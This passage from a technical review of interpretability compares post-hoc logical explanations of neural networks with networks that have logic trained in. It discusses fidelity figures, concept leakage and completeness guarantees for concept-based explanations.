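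As with any pedagogical method, even a perfect imitator would show only what the black box answers, not how it reaches those answers. Delvecchio and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey between rule-guided methods, which constrain what a system can output, and after-the-fact methods, which reconstruct a plausible path to an answer the system has already given.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

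In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using post-hoc explanations of black-box models where the stakes are high. As Leandro summarises her position, we should instead require models that are interpretable by construction in those cases.

A formula that approximates a network may not explain the network's answers to the person who has to act on them. Suppose a formula agrees with a network on 88% of patients. For the other 12%, a doctor can see that the two disagree but has no explanation of the network's answer. For the 88%, the formula and the network may have reached the same answer for different reasons. If the formula agreed with the network on every possible patient, the hospital could use the formula and discard the network.

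One reply is that many networks already exist and people need to examine them. A new interpretable model can't explain why an older network refused someone a loan last year. Ciravegna and colleagues also suggest using their networks to find vulnerabilities in existing systems and to reverse-engineer competitors' products, and building a replacement would accomplish neither. This reply is compatible with Rudin's advice about which model to choose for a new high-stakes decision.

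The other reply is that logic may reduce accuracy. Ciravegna and colleagues accept that interpretable models are enough for simple problems, but argue that they may miss complex relationships in the data. They add that small changes in the input often change these models' decisions abruptly, which can make the models less reliable on new kinds of data.

The measured loss of accuracy from trained-in logic is small on the tasks tested so far. Barbiero and colleagues found their entropy-based network about as accurate as an ordinary one at classifying democracies and birds. On the intensive-care task, where the two networks differed only in their first layer, the entropy-based network classified 79.1% of patients correctly and the ordinary one 77.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

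The image comparisons are less fair. In the bird task, the ordinary network learned from photographs and species names alone, while the entropy-based one also had labels for 108 visual attributes. The extra labels may have hidden some of the accuracy lost to the constraints. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 91.9% on the same attributes, about one percentage point less than the entropy-based network. All of these tasks are much simpler than what large language or vision models do, so the results don't show whether the loss of accuracy would be acceptable in those models.

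If Rudin's standard requires the readable form itself to make the decision, a Logic Explained Network doesn't meet it, because the network's weights make the decision and its formula only approximates what they compute.

### Whether trained-in logic is faithful by construction

In Ciravegna and colleagues' experiments on four tasks, formulas from the μ network had fidelity between 88.4% and 99.8%, and formulas from the ReLU network between 75.6% and 99.9%. These results contradict their claim that explanations from an interpretable-by-design network "will perfectly match the classifier predictions".

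The ψ network had the lowest fidelity of the three, between 51.6% and 77.3%. On the intensive-care patients, its formulas matched the network about half the time. Ciravegna and colleagues rate it the most interpretable because every neuron has its own rule, but a readable rule for each neuron does not guarantee that the combined formula matches the network.

Barbiero and colleagues also call their entropy-based network explainable by design, but its formulas are approximations too. On the patients and the democracies, they were much shorter than the μ network's (3.5 conditions against 15.8, and 3.1 against 9.1) but less faithful (79.1% against 88.4%, and 90.9% against 94.7%). On the birds, they were both shorter and more faithful (99.9% against 95.2%). If the 99.9% is an average over 200 yes-or-no questions, one per species, a formula that always answered "no" would agree with the network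 about 99.5% of the time.

The claim does hold for some designs. Logic of Hypotheses gives the same answers before and after rounding, and a Łukasiewicz network is its formula whenever each neuron is exactly a connective. When a neuron isn't, Leandro replaces it and measures the error with a score, λ:

λ = exp(−mean absolute error)

Leandro treats this score as an advantage over other extraction methods because it measures how accurate the approximation is. For the neuron "2 of {x, y, z}", the closest replacement is wrong for one of eight input combinations. The mean error is 0.125, so λ is 0.88. But each score covers only one neuron, so a formula with ten such replacements has ten scores and no measure of its overall fidelity.

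An exact formula can also be a poor description of the data. In a test without noise, Leandro generated the correct answers from "x1 AND (x3 implies x6)". The training method that can produce exact connectives recovered this formula in one of ten runs and produced a slightly longer one in five.

### Concept leakage

Even an exact formula can mislead its reader if a concept's score carries information that the concept's name doesn't suggest. This problem, called concept leakage, arises most easily in concept bottleneck models, which predict scores for named concepts and then use those scores to predict the class.

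In an invented example, a network has to separate 50 photographs of streets from 50 of desert roads using only the concept "crowd". None of the photographs shows a crowd. If the score recorded only whether there is a crowd, it would be the same for every photograph, and the classifier could get no more than 50 right. But if the detector and the classifier train together, the detector can learn to output 0.3 for streets and 0.1 for desert roads, and a threshold of 0.2 then separates all 100.

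Checking the detector would reveal no errors, since every score is below 0.5 and no photograph contains a crowd. Rounding the scores exposes the leak. A formula that treats "crowd" as true or false gives the same answer for every photograph, so it agrees with the network on only 50 of them. Correcting a score by hand also exposes the leak, because changing a street photograph's score from 0.3 to its true value of 0 makes the network output "desert road".

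Some designs make it easier than others for a classifier to use information that a formula written with concept names can't express. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. The classifier receives the list, which can contain predictive information that is missing from the score.

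The simplest remedy is to pass only rounded values to the classifier, so that each concept contributes a single true or false. The network in the example would then drop to 50% accuracy, which correctly indicates that "crowd" is not enough for the task. Adding a concept such as "buildings" could restore the accuracy. Training the concept detectors first and then freezing them also helps, because they no longer adapt to the class labels. This is only a partial remedy, since a graded score can still correlate with the class.

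Another option is to keep the leftover information in a separate, unnamed component. The formula is then explicitly incomplete, and one can measure how much the predictions depend on that component. Rounding is stricter, but it may reduce accuracy more when the list of concepts is short.

### What completeness guarantees

Kůr and colleagues describe post-hoc and built-in concepts in the same mathematical terms. They split a network at one layer into two functions: h, which turns the input into activations, and g, which turns the activations into the output. For a post-hoc explanation, an encoder turns the activations into concept values, and a decoder approximates the activations from those values.

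Concepts are complete if their values retain enough information to recover the network's output. Let f(x) be the output for an input x, and C(x) the concept values. The completeness error is

the lowest possible error between f(x) and η(C(x)), over all functions η

"Error" means the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference over the inputs. Because η can be any function, this error measures what information the concept values contain, regardless of how easily a person could use them.

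Nobody can try every function, but Kůr and colleagues prove a limit that is easier to calculate:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how far the decoder's rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The fidelity error measures how much the output changes when g receives the rebuilt activations instead. Unlike the fidelity of a rule, it is a difference between output scores. L is the largest factor by which g can magnify a change in the activations. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.3, the fidelity error is at most 0.6, so some function of the concept values must match the original output at least that closely.

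Kůr and colleagues tested the limit on a ResNet-50, using five methods to discover 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The limit held in every case but was loose: the fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. Replacing the decoder and g with other fitted functions reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the decoded predictions were already close to the best they found.

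In a concept bottleneck model, the concept values are the activations that g receives, so nothing has to be rebuilt and the completeness error is zero by definition. This guarantee is weak because it holds even when a concept's name is misleading. In the example with streets and desert roads, the error is zero because the misnamed "crowd" score completely determines the answer. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover what the concepts mean, which needs a separate evaluation.

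Zero completeness error also doesn't guarantee a faithful formula. The μ network takes concept values as its input, so its completeness error is zero, but its formula's prediction differs from the network's for about one patient in nine.

The guarantees don't directly apply to the formulas that Mu and Andreas found for single neurons either. Kůr and colleagues list Network Dissection among the methods that detect a concept without a decoder. Without a decoder, there is no reconstruction error to calculate for Network Dissection or for Mu and Andreas's compositional explanations.

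### Labels, cost and editing

The table compares post-hoc formulas with two kinds of trained-in logic. The two kinds are listed separately because formulas extracted from Logic Explained Networks differ in important ways from formulas that can be read exactly. The ranges come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the approaches.

| | Post-hoc formula | Formula from a Logic Explained Network | Exactly readable formula |
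|---|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions it describes | The existing network's | The new network's | The new network's |
| Fidelity | Has to be measured | 52% to 99.9% | 100%, given the concepts |
| Accuracy of the classifier | Unchanged | Close to ordinary networks on small tasks | Lower on average in Logic of Hypotheses |
| Formula size | Up to ten concepts per neuron, over 500 conditions for some class rules | About 3 to 97 conditions | Varies with the design |
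| Concept labels | For probing data, or none for rules over units | For training data, unless the inputs are readable | Usually the same |
| Computing cost | A search or proof for each explanation | New training, then quick extraction | New training, which may fail |
| Effect of editing the formula | None on the network | None on the network | Changes the classifier |

For tables of patient data, neither approach needs extra concept labels, because the columns already have names. For images, trained-in logic can need many more labels than a post-hoc method. The bird collection has 11,788 photographs with 312 attributes each, or about 3.7 million entries, and Barbiero and colleagues had to clean them because they were noisy. Dalal and colleagues needed object lists for only 1,370 photographs to label neurons in a trained network. A post-hoc method can also add a concept and repeat the search,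 whereas a concept bottleneck model has to be retrained.

The amount of computation required depends on how many explanations someone needs. A finished network needs no more training, but the optimal search took 96 minutes per neuron on Broden, and some proofs about single predictions timed out after several minutes. A Logic Explained Network is quick to explain once trained, but the μ network needs a separate small network for each class, so 200 bird species require 200 of them. If the existing classifier is very large, replacing it may take far more computation than any search for formulas.

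The approaches differ most clearly when someone edits the logic. In a Łukasiewicz network, changing a neuron's constant can turn an AND into an OR in both the formula and the classifier. Deleting a condition from a μ network's printed formula doesn't change the network's predictions. Changing them would require retraining the network or using the formula to make the decisions, and in the intensive-care study the formulas were less accurate than the networks.

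A formula can still affect how people use a network without changing its weights. Ciravegna and colleagues extracted formulas linking bird species to visual attributes and used them to check a separate image network that predicted both. The system could reject a photograph when the predicted attributes and species contradicted the formulas, which made the image network considerably more accurate against photographs altered to fool it. The ReLU network's formulas gave the best protection but took longer to check because they were longer.

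### Comparisons on the same data

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared formulas extracted from an ordinary network with those extracted from a logic-trained one, using the same data and measures. Recent studies mostly compare methods within one approach. For example, Geng and colleagues compared two post-hoc methods, while Bizzaro and Daniele compared their network mainly with other models designed to produce rules.

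Delvecchio and colleagues looked more broadly at systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. They started from 172 papers published between 2017 and 2024 and found that many used artificial tasks tailored to the method they introduced. The baselines were also unreliable, because different papers reported different results for the same black-box models on WN18RR, a test of predicting missing links between words.

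Several accuracy gaps between rule-based and black-box systems may also have had other causes. A system that used logic to detect misleading combinations of text and images scored a few points below its black-box rival, but the rival probably had better vision models. QA-NatVer, which checks factual claims by building logical proofs, lost accuracy because it had a small training set, while the competing system could learn without labels. In one test of extracting relations from documents, the rule-based system was clearly better. These studies compare accuracy, so they provide no evidence about which systems' explanations are more faithful.

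Comparing results across papers is no safer, even when they study the same disease. On heart-disease records, Craven and Shavlik's post-hoc tree was 81.8% accurate, and Leandro's three training methods averaged between 57% and 61%. The networks, features and test patients differed, so these results don't show that post-hoc logic is more accurate. Soegeng and colleagues also used heart-disease data but reported an AUC of 0.931, which can't be converted into either of the other measures.

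The intensive-care experiment remains the closest to a like-for-like test, since it used the same patients, concepts and designs in both roles, but it lacks a baseline. A μ network trained only on the patients' outcomes would agree with any reasonably accurate black box on most patients, without having learned anything from it. The imitator's formula is informative about the black box only to the extent that the imitator agrees with the black box more often than such a network would, and Ciravegna and colleagues don't report this comparison.
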